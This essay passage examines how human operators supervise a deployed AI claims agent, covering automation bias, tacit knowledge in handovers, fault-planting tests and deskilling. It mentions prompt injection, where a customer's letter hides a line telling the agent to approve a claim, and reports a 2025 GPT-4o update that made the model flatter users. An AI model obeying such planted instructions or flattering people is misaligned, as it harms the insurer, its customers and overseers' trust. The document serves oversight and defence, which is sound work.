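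So experience more than doubled the share of correct ratings when the AI was wrong, but the experts still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. The experimenters invented the AI's suggestions, and a real product would probably make fewer mistakes, so these percentages may not apply in a hospital. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a similar advantage in a simulation with 20 radiology residents. The odds of automation bias were about 90% lower among those with more training. This difference is very large, but the sample was very small, and the residents read descriptions of cases without seeing the scans.

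Experts can also make the opposite mistake of overruling a system that is right. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomized study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well on its own. Despite their medical knowledge, the doctors may not have known when to trust the model.

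Having the AI explain its answers has been a disappointing remedy so far. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can occasionally increase people's trust in a wrong recommendation. It also reports that people defer to an AI more when its answer is harder to check. A handler can check in a minute whether a policy covers hotels, so she is more likely to catch a mistake about hotel coverage than an inflated price for a ceiling.

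Explanations and warnings can also seem to work when they don't. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) highlights an old distinction in monitoring research between how well people can tell faults from normal behaviour and how readily they call something a fault. Decades of studies found that decision aids can change how readily people report faults without making them better at telling the difference.

Suppose a handler reviews 100 payments, of which ten are wrong. She rejects five of the wrong ones and five of the good ones. After a talk about the dangers of AI, she rejects eight of the wrong ones and 20 of the good ones. She catches more errors because she has become more suspicious, but by the usual statistical measure she is no better at telling a wrong payment from a good one, and 15 more customers have to wait for their money. A fluent explanation may do the reverse and make her approve more of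 both.

An evaluation therefore has to include correct outputs as well as faulty ones. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) included both when it compared several ways of making people think before they accept an AI's plan for a piece of writing. Three of the five projects contained planted errors. Participants generally judged those less accurately than the two without errors, as one would expect from people inclined to approve.

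The most direct test of functional knowledge is to teach people where a model fails. When Mozannar and colleagues tried this in 2023, the teaching helped people make better use of an image-recognition system but didn't help them answer exam questions with GPT-3.5. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues investigated why in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025).

Part of the answer was how the studies measured success. Mozannar and colleagues counted how many questions people got right with the model's help. But someone may correctly distrust the model's answer to an algebra problem and still be unable to solve it. Stringham and colleagues instead asked people to predict whether the model would succeed or fail on each question. The teaching helped by that measure, but it still did not raise the number of correct answers.

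Functional knowledge helped people notice possible faults, but they needed mathematics to correct them. Claims handlers should be better placed than Stringham's participants, because they settled claims themselves before they had the agent. Some of the people who checked AI grading for Faas and colleagues worked out a similar approach on their own. They preferred to look for the kinds of answer to which the AI tended to give too many points, rather than check every test.

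These experiments show that subject expertise and knowledge of a model's weak spots each help with part of the job. None of them compared people who had built an AI system with trained people who hadn't, so we don't yet know whether a builder would catch more of the same errors.

### What the builders of a trained model know

Kieras could describe every connection in the phaser panel because someone had designed it. The developers of a language model write the program that trains it and choose the training data, but the model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that training adjusts until the outputs improve. So no engineer at the lab can point to a line of code that makes the model read 04/03 as 3 April.

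Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained models, can link some patterns of internal activity to recognisable concepts and trace parts of how a model reaches some answers. But they cannot yet explain most of a large model's behaviour the way an engineer can explain a circuit, or list in advance all the inputs on which it will fail.

The lab's people know their training choices, such as which kinds of text they used and what behaviour they rewarded. If they added a large collection of American documents to the latest version, that is a good first place to look for the cause of the misread dates. They also have test results, often for many versions of the model, and a history of past failures, which may include repairs they tried and abandoned. They may also know some triggers, meaning inputs that reliably set off a fault, such as a date in a certain format or a sentence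 in a customer's letter that the agent mistakes for an instruction.

Operators could learn many of these things by accident, but it would take months and cost customers money. A builder who keeps quiet about a known trigger leaves operators in much the same position as the 737 MAX pilots who had never heard of MCAS.

Turning test results into a useful warning takes further work. Stringham and colleagues examined how several models did on 4,900 school mathematics problems, each labelled with the skill it required. They looked for skills on which a model got at least a third of the problems wrong. GPT-4o had one such skill, GPT-3.5 had five and Claude 3 Sonnet had seven. A user who had memorised one model's weak spots would have had to learn a new set for the next model.

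GPT-4o's one weak spot accounted for only 11% of its errors. The other 89% were spread over skills that it mostly handled well, so a user couldn't have used a simple rule to anticipate them. Newer models make far fewer mistakes on such problems, but the remaining mistakes aren't necessarily easier to describe.

Stringham and colleagues then tested whether software could find these weak spots without seeing the labels. They tried four methods, some of which asked a language model to read the wrong answers and describe what they had in common, while others first grouped similar questions. One method came close to recovering the known patterns, but the one that Mozannar and colleagues had used did not, which may partly explain why their teaching failed. A lab can therefore have a complete record of a model's mistakes on a test and still not know what to tell its customers.

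Much of the builders' advantage may come from the tests they can run, more than from their understanding of the system. The lab can run the same claim through the old and new models. It can also change one word in the customer's letter to see whether the decision changes, and repeat this 1,000 times overnight. A claims handler with the same tools could learn a good deal about the system without knowing how it was trained. The tests would not show her why it behaves as it does, but the lab's engineers often don't know why either.

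The software firm's knowledge is closer to that of a traditional engineer. Its people wrote the agent's instructions and built the lookup tool, and they can read both, so the engineer could trace the hotel payments to a specific change. If the fault had been in the model, she might have learned only that it appeared with the new version and disappeared with the old one. That would be enough to choose a version, but not to repair the new one.

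Repairs are less certain too. An engineer can correct the lookup tool and check that it now returns the right policy. To correct a habit of the model, the lab has to train it further or the software firm has to change the instructions, and either may alter how the agent treats other claims. The firm's abandoned instruction to check every line of a repair estimate changed the agent's handling of other claims in this way. So the people doing the repair need to know what others have tried and have a wide range of old claims to test the result on. The insurer has the claims, and its handlers know what the right decisions were.

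### Matching the knowledge to the step

The evidence supports leaving the first three steps mainly to trained operators, provided the builders tell them about known failures and triggers, and someone explains any behaviour that looks like a fault but isn't, such as a trading strategy's planned losses. Stopping the system takes the least knowledge of how it works. The manager has to know which switch to use and what will happen to half-finished claims, and should have practised stopping the system.

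The case for keeping builders available is strongest for finding the cause of a fault and repairing it. Operators who have a description of how the parts connect can do more to find the cause than operators usually do. They also have to call the builders early when nobody knows how far a fault extends, because the manager needs to know that to decide how much to stop.

| Step | Knowledge it needs | Is functional knowledge enough? | Who usually has it |
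|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing a fault | The subject, the system's normal behaviour and its known weak spots | Mostly, together with subject expertise | Operators for single cases, builders for patterns across customers |
| Judging whether it matters | What the error costs, whom it harms and how far it may extend | Often, but not if the behaviour is deliberate or the cause affects other cases | The deployer's managers and senior operators, with advice from the builders |
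| Stopping the system | How to stop it and what happens to unfinished work | Yes, with practice and the authority to act | Operators and the deployer's managers |
| Finding the cause | How the parts connect, what has changed and how to rerun the case | Rarely | The software firm for instructions and tools, the lab for the model, the deployer for its own data |
| Repairing it | Why the system is as it is, which repairs have failed and how to test a new one | No | Builders, with operators to judge whether the new decisions are right |

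## How much of the builders' knowledge can be passed on?

Operators can find the cause of a fault, or help repair it, only if they have some of the builders' knowledge. The easiest way to pass it on is for the builders to write it down before they leave. People have tried this with lasers, software and nuclear warheads, but documents alone have mostly not been enough.

### Seven laboratories and one laser

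In early 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at ordinary air pressure. The equipment cost £2,000 at most, and anyone who had built the simpler version once could build another in a few days. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins traced how the technique spread to seven British laboratories.

Collins interviewed people at all seven laboratories and later at five in North America. No laboratory had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. Those that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. Learning from an intermediary did not work either. Collins twice heard of failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

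The missing detail was often small. A circuit diagram shows a wire between a capacitor and an electrode, but not how long the wire should be. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins recalled that people who worked from the diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long for the laser to work. Anyone who had visited another laboratory would have built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

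The builders could not have listed all these details because they didn't know which ones mattered. One laboratory gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that tried to follow the equations couldn't overcome the difficulties. Another filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. One developer told Collins that he had four contradictory theories of how the laser worked.

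Some of the trouble came from secrecy between competing laboratories. Physicists wrote the early articles mainly to establish who had been first, and one scientist said he told visitors "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Collins also chose a new technique, where unwritten skill is easier to see, and he called the case untypical. But even after a much fuller article appeared, with scale drawings and part numbers, a laboratory that wanted to build from it began by phoning the authors.

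*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a later case in which Western physicists needed about 20 years to repeat a Russian measurement on sapphire. Collins attributes at least part of the delay to tacit knowledge.

The laser builders knew when they had failed because the laser did not fire, but a claims handler who missed something important at the handoff may not find out until a customer complains a year later.

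### Naur's dead programs

In *Programming as Theory Building*, the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur (1985) argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' own understanding, which he called their theory of the program. Programmers who have this theory can explain which part of the world each piece of code deals with and why the code is as it is. They can also change the program without spoiling its design. To do so, they must recognise that a new demand resembles something the program already does, and Naur thought nobody could write complete rules for judging resemblance, any more than for recognising a face.

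In one of his two examples, a team had written a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. A second team wanted to extend it and received the full documentation, annotated code and personal advice. Several of the second team's main proposals made no use of features that the documentation discussed at length. The original team spotted this instantly and suggested simpler changes. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the original team's advice. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but so many additions had piled up that it was no longer useful.

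The other example is closer to the insurer's position. A company sold a system for monitoring factories, with about 200,000 lines of code in each installation. The programmers who ran an installation received documentation and full guidance from the producer, but regularly had problems because they misunderstood the documents. The producer's own fault finders, who had worked on the system full time since its design, could easily solve these problems. They relied on their memory and the annotated code, and couldn't think of any other document that would help them.

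Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that understands it breaks up, even if computers go on running it. He wrote that reviving it from documents alone is "strictly impossible" and that a new team would do better to start again.

That is a strong conclusion to draw from two anecdotes, and it applies mainly to people who change a program. Embedded Artistry's *Programming as Theory Building*, a set of notes on Naur's essay, points out that people can use plenty of software without knowing how it works, as long as somebody else maintains it. Most claims handlers are in that position. But the people running the factory systems still had to call the producer regularly.

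### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material used in some American nuclear warheads. The government closed the plant that made it in the 1990s. In 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, started a programme to refurbish one type and needed more Fogbank. By then it had few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew how to make the material had retired or left, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009). (The GAO, or Government Accountability Office, audits federal agencies for Congress.)

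The agency built a new plant, but in March 2007 it found problems with the final batches. It finished the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late. The extra cost was $69 million, which included $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million to develop a substitute and $24 million to keep an assembly plant ready in the meantime.

The new team eventually traced the fault to an impurity. The old purification process had left some in the material, and a later production step depended on it. The new process removed more of the impurity, which made the product worse. Nobody had documented or tested for this dependence in the 1980s, so fuller records might not have prevented the problem. The engineers now add the impurity on purpose and measure it.

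The NNSA denied that it had ever lost the recipe. In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it said that retirements had complicated the work and that the new material was "as good as, if not better than, the original product". The GAO also put much of the blame on management, so lost knowledge explains only part of the $69 million. The NNSA opened the new plant about a year late, and for a time it stopped funding a pilot plant where staff were relearning the process.

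Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026), which designs warheads, has since devoted an issue of its magazine to how it preserves and teaches what its staff know.

### What people can write down

Fogbank also gives some support to the case for good records. Once the engineers understood the impurity, they could write it into the procedure. Collins's advice about the capacitor would fit in a short note. Much design knowledge, including the reason for the insurer's €2,000 payment limit, could be written down too, but it goes unrecorded because the builders are busy or don't realise that anyone will need it.

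Builders can also pass on knowledge as tests. Suppose the software firm keeps 30 claims on which the agent once copied the repair firm's total without checking it. Anyone who later changes the agent's instructions can rerun those claims to see whether the fault has returned, even if they have never heard of it. The test won't explain the fault, but it will still work long after the engineer who found it has left.

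A trial run can reveal things the builders forgot to mention. *Replication after Collins*, a 2026 study of how psychologists repeat one another's experiments, describes how trying to repeat an experiment makes researchers think about the role of skill and experience, and about what counts as the same experiment. The software firm could ask a handler to run the agent from the documents while its engineers watched in silence. The engineers would add a line to the documents wherever she got stuck.

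Other knowledge is harder to write down. An engineer may sense that a new fault resembles an old one, and she can give examples of such resemblances but no complete rule for recognizing them. Collins and Evans say in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy* that people can gain this sort of knowledge only through contact with those who have it.

Builders also can't write down what they don't know the system depends on. Suppose that during the trial a clerk at the insurer straightened every crooked scan before the agent read it, and nobody thought of this as part of the system. When the clerk moves to another department, the agent starts misreading repair estimates, and neither company knows why.

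Sometimes the knowledge belongs to a group. Taber (2013), reviewing a later book by Collins, describes Collins's view that an important form of tacit knowledge is located in society, not in any one person. At the insurer, handlers develop a shared sense of what counts as a reasonable repair bill by asking each other about difficult cases. The software firm's engineers can't pass this on because they had to rely on the handlers for it themselves.

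### The documents that come with an AI model

AI labs usually publish a system card with each major model. It describes the lab's tests of, for example, whether the model helps people make weapons, how often it refuses harmless requests, and whether it obeys instructions hidden in a document. Hidden instructions are a danger to the insurer because a customer could add a line to a letter telling the agent to approve the claim. The claims manager could learn from the card that such attacks sometimes work, but not how often they would work on her agent, because the lab tested the model without the software firm's instructions and tools. The card also wouldn't cover claims for broken windscreens.

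The lab's usage documentation explains how to send requests to the model, connect it to tools and choose a version. It is mainly for the software firm's engineers, but the insurer's IT team should read the part about when the lab retires old models. That will tell them whether the software firm can keep a promise to leave the old version running for 30 days.

Test results are useful to an operator if the tests resemble the operator's work. A lab's scores on mathematics and programming problems do not show how an agent will handle a claim for a burst pipe. The software firm's tests on old claims are much more relevant, but the firm may treat them as a trade secret or be unable to share other customers' data. Some customers, such as the Pentagon, do their own testing.

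A list of known failures is useful when the failures follow a pattern. Most of GPT-4o's mistakes in school mathematics don't, and in such cases a short list can omit most of the failures operators will encounter, even if the builders wrote it honestly.

Change notes can be incomplete because the builder does not know what has changed. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and unintentionally made it much more inclined to flatter users and agree with them. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It later explained that it had not announced the change because it expected it to be subtle, and that its release notes had contained too little information. Its tests before release had looked good but did not check for flattery, and it released the update even though some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. If an insurer's agent became more agreeable in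 this way, it would probably pay a larger number of doubtful claims, and the notes would not have warned the insurer.

### Sending people as well as paper

The laboratories Collins studied learned from visits, phone calls and exchanges of staff, and AI companies now lend what they call forward deployed engineers to their customers on a large scale. *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?* (Orosz, 2025) defines them as software engineers who alternate between a customer's team and their employer's product team. The software company Palantir pioneered the role, and until 2016 it had more forward deployed engineers than ordinary software engineers.

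OpenAI launched a separate business for this work, the OpenAI Deployment Company, in May 2026. OpenAI said the business would start with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists from its purchase of the consulting firm Tomoro. A second purchase in July brought the number of engineers into the hundreds, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026). Anthropic and several investment firms formed a company called Ode, which has about 160 engineers, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*.

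Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has committed $1 billion to its own programme. Quartz (2026) reports that AWS will send five or six engineers to each customer for about 45 days, from a workforce of thousands. Amazon says that many of the engineers also build its AI services, and that it designed the programme to leave customers self-sufficient when a deployment ends.

An insurer that took part could have two claims handlers sit with the engineers and ask why each instruction was there. This would give the handlers some of the contact that Naur and Collins thought necessary. But 45 days is short. In the earlier example, the claims agent began to overpay for water damage five months after launch, and by then these engineers would have moved on to their third or fourth customer after the insurer. *Thousands of specialized engineers deployed by AWS, Anthropic* (Hale, 2026) links the programmes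 to the need to prove that AI is worth the investment, which may leave the engineers little time to teach people to catch the AI's mistakes.

The visitors may not know everything about the system either. An engineer who joined OpenAI when it bought a consulting firm can explain the agent she built for the customer. But if she didn't help train the model inside it, she may be no more able to explain the model than the intermediaries in Collins's study were to explain the laser.

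AI may take over part of this work. AWS wants its AI agents to keep running at the customer's business after human engineers finish the initial work, according to CIO Dive. The Information's *Google Says Its AI Can Do the Work of Forward Deployed Engineers* reports that Google thinks AI can automate some of these engineers' work. An AI assistant with access to the code and logs could probably show a handler which policy text the claims agent had used, even at midnight. But she couldn't learn from it why the engineers had rejected another design unless they had recorded the reason. The customer would also have to supervise the assistant.

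The insurer could also run the old and new supervision side by side for the last month before the handoff, which would need less travel. Each day, the engineers and handlers would separately review the same 50 payments and then compare their answers. If an engineer had questioned a payment that a handler passed, the engineer would explain why. Sometimes the handler would be right, because she knew the policy better. This method needs two sets of reviewers for a month, and they would learn only about faults that occur in that month.

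The two groups could therefore handle the first few incidents after the handoff together. An engineer might lead the first investigation while a handler follows every step, and then they would swap roles for the next one. Naur recommended much the same for new programmers. He compared it to learning a musical instrument, where the student has to play under guidance.

After that, the handlers need a support line. The factory customers in Naur's example show how useful one can be, provided the person who answers has worked on the system. But builders get tired of answering. The British laboratory that helped most of the others became harder to reach as enquiries increased. One of the laser's inventors told Collins that invitations to conferences and lectures had stopped his development programme for a year. The insurer would be wise to pay for a fixed amount of a named engineer's time, perhaps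 ten hours a month for the first year, instead of relying on goodwill.

### A handover pack for the claims agent

For the invented insurer, the software firm's engineers might prepare a pack like this before they leave:

| Item | What it contains | What the handlers still won't know |
|---|---|---|
| Diagram | Which documents the agent reads, in what order, and what it does if one is missing | Whether the model inside the agent uses them correctly |
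| Reasons | Why the payment limit is €2,000, and why the firm dropped the instruction to check every line | Reasons that seemed too obvious to record |
| Known faults | Copied repair totals, misread handwriting and hidden instructions, with two example claims for each | Faults that nobody has met yet |
| Normal figures | The usual payment for each type of damage, and the share of claims the agent passes to a person | Why a figure has moved |
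| Test claims | 300 closed claims with the correct decisions, and a tool for rerunning them | How the agent treats claims unlike these |
| Stopping and restarting | Who may stop which payments, and what happens to unfinished claims | Whether people will dare to do it with a backlog |
| Changes | The current model version, every change to the instructions, and the test results after each | What the lab changed inside the model |
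| Contacts | Two named engineers, their hours and how quickly they must answer | Who will replace them if they leave |

If time is short, the engineers should start with the reasons and the known faults. The insurer could work out the normal figures from its own records in an afternoon, but it could not reconstruct a design that the firm tried for a week and abandoned. The engineers may have forgotten some of this, so a handler could go through the old versions of the instructions with them and ask what problem each change was meant to solve. Three or four hours of this would probably produce more than asking them to "document the system".

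The pack also has to be short enough to read. A handler checking a doubtful payment will look at two pages of known faults, but probably not at 200 pages of specifications. The insurer should also get the long version, for its IT team and for any other firm that might take over the agent.

### Planting faults

A signature on the handover pack shows only that somebody received it. To test whether the handlers can supervise the agent, the software firm can plant faults in a copy of the agent and see which ones the handlers find.

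The six handlers who will supervise the agent after the handoff take a five-day test. Each reviews 40 closed claims a day, the number they will review in normal work, so together they review 1,200. No real money moves. The engineers have planted ten faults that each cause 12 wrong decisions, so 120 decisions are wrong and 1,080 are right. Four of the faults are in the pack, three are variations on those, and three are new. The handlers know this is a test but not how many faults there are.

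To pass, the team must find at least eight of the ten faults, including every fault that would cost more than €10,000 a week. The handlers must say what the bad payments have in common, not just reject one of them. They may wrongly question at most 5% of the good decisions, or 54 claims. They must stop the right group of payments within one working day of noticing a fault, and describe each fault well enough for an engineer to reproduce it without calling them back.

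The team finds seven faults and fails. It caught all four from the pack, two of the variations and one of the new faults, and wrongly questioned 43 good decisions, or about 4%. These were the three it missed:

- The agent copied repair totals without checking them, but only on bills under €300, which the handlers had barely looked at.
- It treated Swiss francs as euros, which changed each payment only slightly.
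- It stopped asking customers for photographs of minor damage, so there was nothing odd on the screen to notice.

More training should help with the small bills. An automatic currency check would catch the francs more reliably than a tired person. For the missing photographs, the screen needs to list the documents the agent did not request. The handlers then retake the test with different faults, since they already know these. Until the handlers pass, the engineers stay on or the insurer lowers the payment limit.

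Two engineers from the software firm who did not plant the faults could review the same claims. If they found nine faults and the handlers found seven, the insurer would have a rough measure of what was not passed on in the handover. If the engineers also found seven, more lessons from them would probably not help much. The experiments described earlier did not include this comparison, so even a small test would be informative.

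Ten faults are too few to judge a team with confidence. If all faults were equally hard to find, a team that could find only 60% of them would reach eight out of ten by luck about one time in six. With 20 faults and a pass mark of 16, it would pass by luck about one time in 20. A team that could find 90% would pass either test more than nine times in ten. The larger test would take twice as long if the insurer kept the same mix of good and bad decisions.

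The handlers will also be more alert than usual, because they know about the test and because one decision in ten is wrong. The insurer should therefore treat the result as optimistic and occasionally plant a fault in ordinary work, with a safeguard to stop the payment.

The contract could hold back a fifth of the software firm's fee until the handlers pass. The firm would then have a reason to teach them well, but also to plant easy faults. The insurer could ask for a list of 40 possible faults and have an independent reviewer secretly choose which to use. The reviewer could add real incidents from other insurers, or tricks that a senior handler has seen customers try.

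None of these people would have thought of the clerk who straightened the scans. To find a dependence like that, the insurer has to change the agent's surroundings but not the agent. The insurer could run the test for one day on scans the clerk hasn't straightened, for another with a slow connection to the policy database, and for a third while the people who usually help the agent are on holiday.

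## How supervisors lose the knowledge they need

Suppose the insurer's six handlers retake the test and find nine of the ten planted faults. A year later, two of them have left, the other four have settled almost no claims themselves, and the lab has replaced the model twice. The team might well fail another test of the same kind, even though everyone has done their job.

### Skills that fade without use

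In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described how supervisors lose the knowledge they need in process industries such as chemicals. Engineers automate the parts of the job they know how to automate, which leaves the operator mostly watching the process and taking over when something goes wrong. But operators lose skills they don't use. A practised operator can move a process to a new setting in a few smooth steps, while someone who has only been watching tends to overshoot and then can't tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own adjustments. Taking over also requires more skill than usual, because the process is already malfunctioning.

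Judgement fades too. Bainbridge argued that people learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, and that they recall this knowledge easily only if they use it often. She worried that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills. The insurer still relies on such people, because its handlers settled claims for years before it started using the agent.

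Judgement may fade faster than manual skill. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with conventional instruments. Most still handled the controls well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. A claims handler's work is nearly all judgement.

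The most discussed evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting polyps at the end of 2021. The system was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors still did many examinations without it. The researchers compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before the system arrived with 648 from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

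The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. But they had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier. The researchers told The Hospitalist that the fall was steepest at centres with the highest starting rates, and took this as a sign that even very skilled doctors are vulnerable. But unusually high rates also tend to drop back by chance.

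*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such decline in Norway. Mori also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI system, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. Among the six experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm was 28.3% before and 27.2% after, a difference that chance could easily explain. Three of the six improved and the rest got worse.

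Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were alternating between working with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. So the Polish drop could come from a habit that wears off, such as waiting for the system to mark a polyp. The Norwegian count also left out polyps under 5 mm, so it would miss the effect if doctors who get used to AI mainly overlook the smallest growths. That explanation is consistent with the Polish data, in which the number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. The Norwegian results don't rule out a moderate decline either, because they are compatible with anything from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp to 12% higher. The October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in the Polish study.

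The usual remedy is to practise without the machine. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them simulator practice where that was impossible. In a letter that shares the Polish study's title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call for scheduled "AI-off" work and separate records of how well doctors do with and without AI. The European Society for Organ Transplantation recommends similar practice in its position paper, *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, but so far these proposals are only recommendations.

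The Polish figures give some reason to doubt that practice alone is enough. After the AI system arrived, the doctors still did nearly half of the examinations in the study without it (648 of 1,382), and their results fell anyway. If AI caused the decline, working without it part of the time wasn't enough to prevent it. Feedback might have helped, because a doctor who overlooks an adenoma doesn't find out at the time. The insurer could provide feedback fairly easily by having each handler settle ten claims a week without seeing the agent's answers, then compare her decisions with a senior colleague's.

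### Watching without following

A handler who has kept all her skills can still lose track of what the agent is currently doing. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied this problem in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. They gave people a navigation task and an expert system (a program that applies rules taken from human experts) to help with it, and then the expert system failed. People took longer to decide for themselves in the conditions that had left them with a poorer grasp of the situation, and that grasp depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely reason was that people take in information passively when a machine makes the decisions.

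A 2021 presentation to the US National Academies used a meta-analysis to describe this problem in two stages. As automation increases, people monitor the underlying process less, so they may not notice a failure. When the automation fails, they also understand less of what it is doing, so they step in wrongly, too late or not at all.

Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Asking them to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also warned that an automatic system can hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control. A claims agent that retries a failing tool until it gets some answer could hide a fault in the same way.

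One countermeasure is to leave people part of the task. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored arrangements between fully manual and fully automatic control as a way to keep operators involved. Seyfert's traders had a similar role, since they spent the day changing settings and following the news. At the insurer, the agent could collect the documents for larger claims while the handler works out the payment.

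Asking the handler to work out every payment and then check the agent's version could make things worse. Bainbridge describes a study by Ephrath in which people did worse with a computer's help, because they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. Rotation avoids this by separating the two tasks, so a handler might review the agent's decisions for half an hour and then settle her own claims for an hour. The half-hour limit comes from watching displays, though, and reading claims is more varied work, so the insurer would need to test how long its own handlers stay alert.

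### Newcomers who never do the job

The successors of the two handlers who left have never settled a claim without the agent. The European transplant specialists call the danger of never learning a skill "never-skilling", as opposed to deskilling, which is the loss of a skill already learned.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how access to AI affects people learning something new. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research in the company's fellowship programme. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half could ask a GPT-4o-based assistant that could write the complete solution. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

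The group with AI scored 17% lower on the quiz and did not finish significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a supervisor needs most. People without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how to find errors. The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience. More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, although Anthropic describes them as mostly junior.

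Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four people had it write all their code. They finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. Seven asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. They took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Two let it write the code, then questioned it until they understood the result, and scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the high scorers may just have been more curious. The session lasted about an hour, so nobody knows what the participants would have learned in a month.

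*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles in three phases and could ask for AI help only in the middle one. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, and people asked more often when help was cheaper. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users whose practice showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among users linked to the teams for two major international contests. This may be because the best programmers use AI to practise harder, while others use it to avoid practice.

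These results don't show that whole professions are losing skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that companies can observe AI use on a huge scale but not what their staff learn from it, and that the experiments that measure learning are small. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial is mildly reassuring, because its seven less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI and did about as well without it afterward as they had at the start. But each had done at least 100 colonoscopies beforehand, and three did 25 or fewer in the last phase.

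The obvious remedy is for the insurer to have newcomers first settle perhaps 300 claims by hand, with an experienced colleague reviewing each decision. This fits Kessel and Wickens's results on training by hand and Bainbridge's view that people need practice and feedback to make sense of what they learn in a classroom.

The insurer would have to enforce the rule. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people in the group without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about 25% still did. The researchers had to recruit elsewhere and check screen recordings. A gentler approach is to build reminders into the assistant. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that people hand over less of their thinking to an AI when feedback makes them reflect on how they think. Handing over less should help people learn, but it doesn't guarantee they will spot a bad claim a year later.

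### Old code at Knight Capital

Firms that run their own software can lose track of it too. Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of code it had stopped using nine years earlier. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's investigation, gives the history.

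Knight used a program to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the exchanges. One of its features, Power Peg, used a counter to stop sending small orders once the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, its staff moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not test Power Peg again. After that change, Power Peg would have kept sending orders indefinitely if anyone had switched it on.

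In July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag, or on-off setting, that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth. No second person checked the installation, and Knight had no written rule requiring a check.

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, one of Knight's systems began emailing staff about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 such emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag switched on Power Peg, which turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes.

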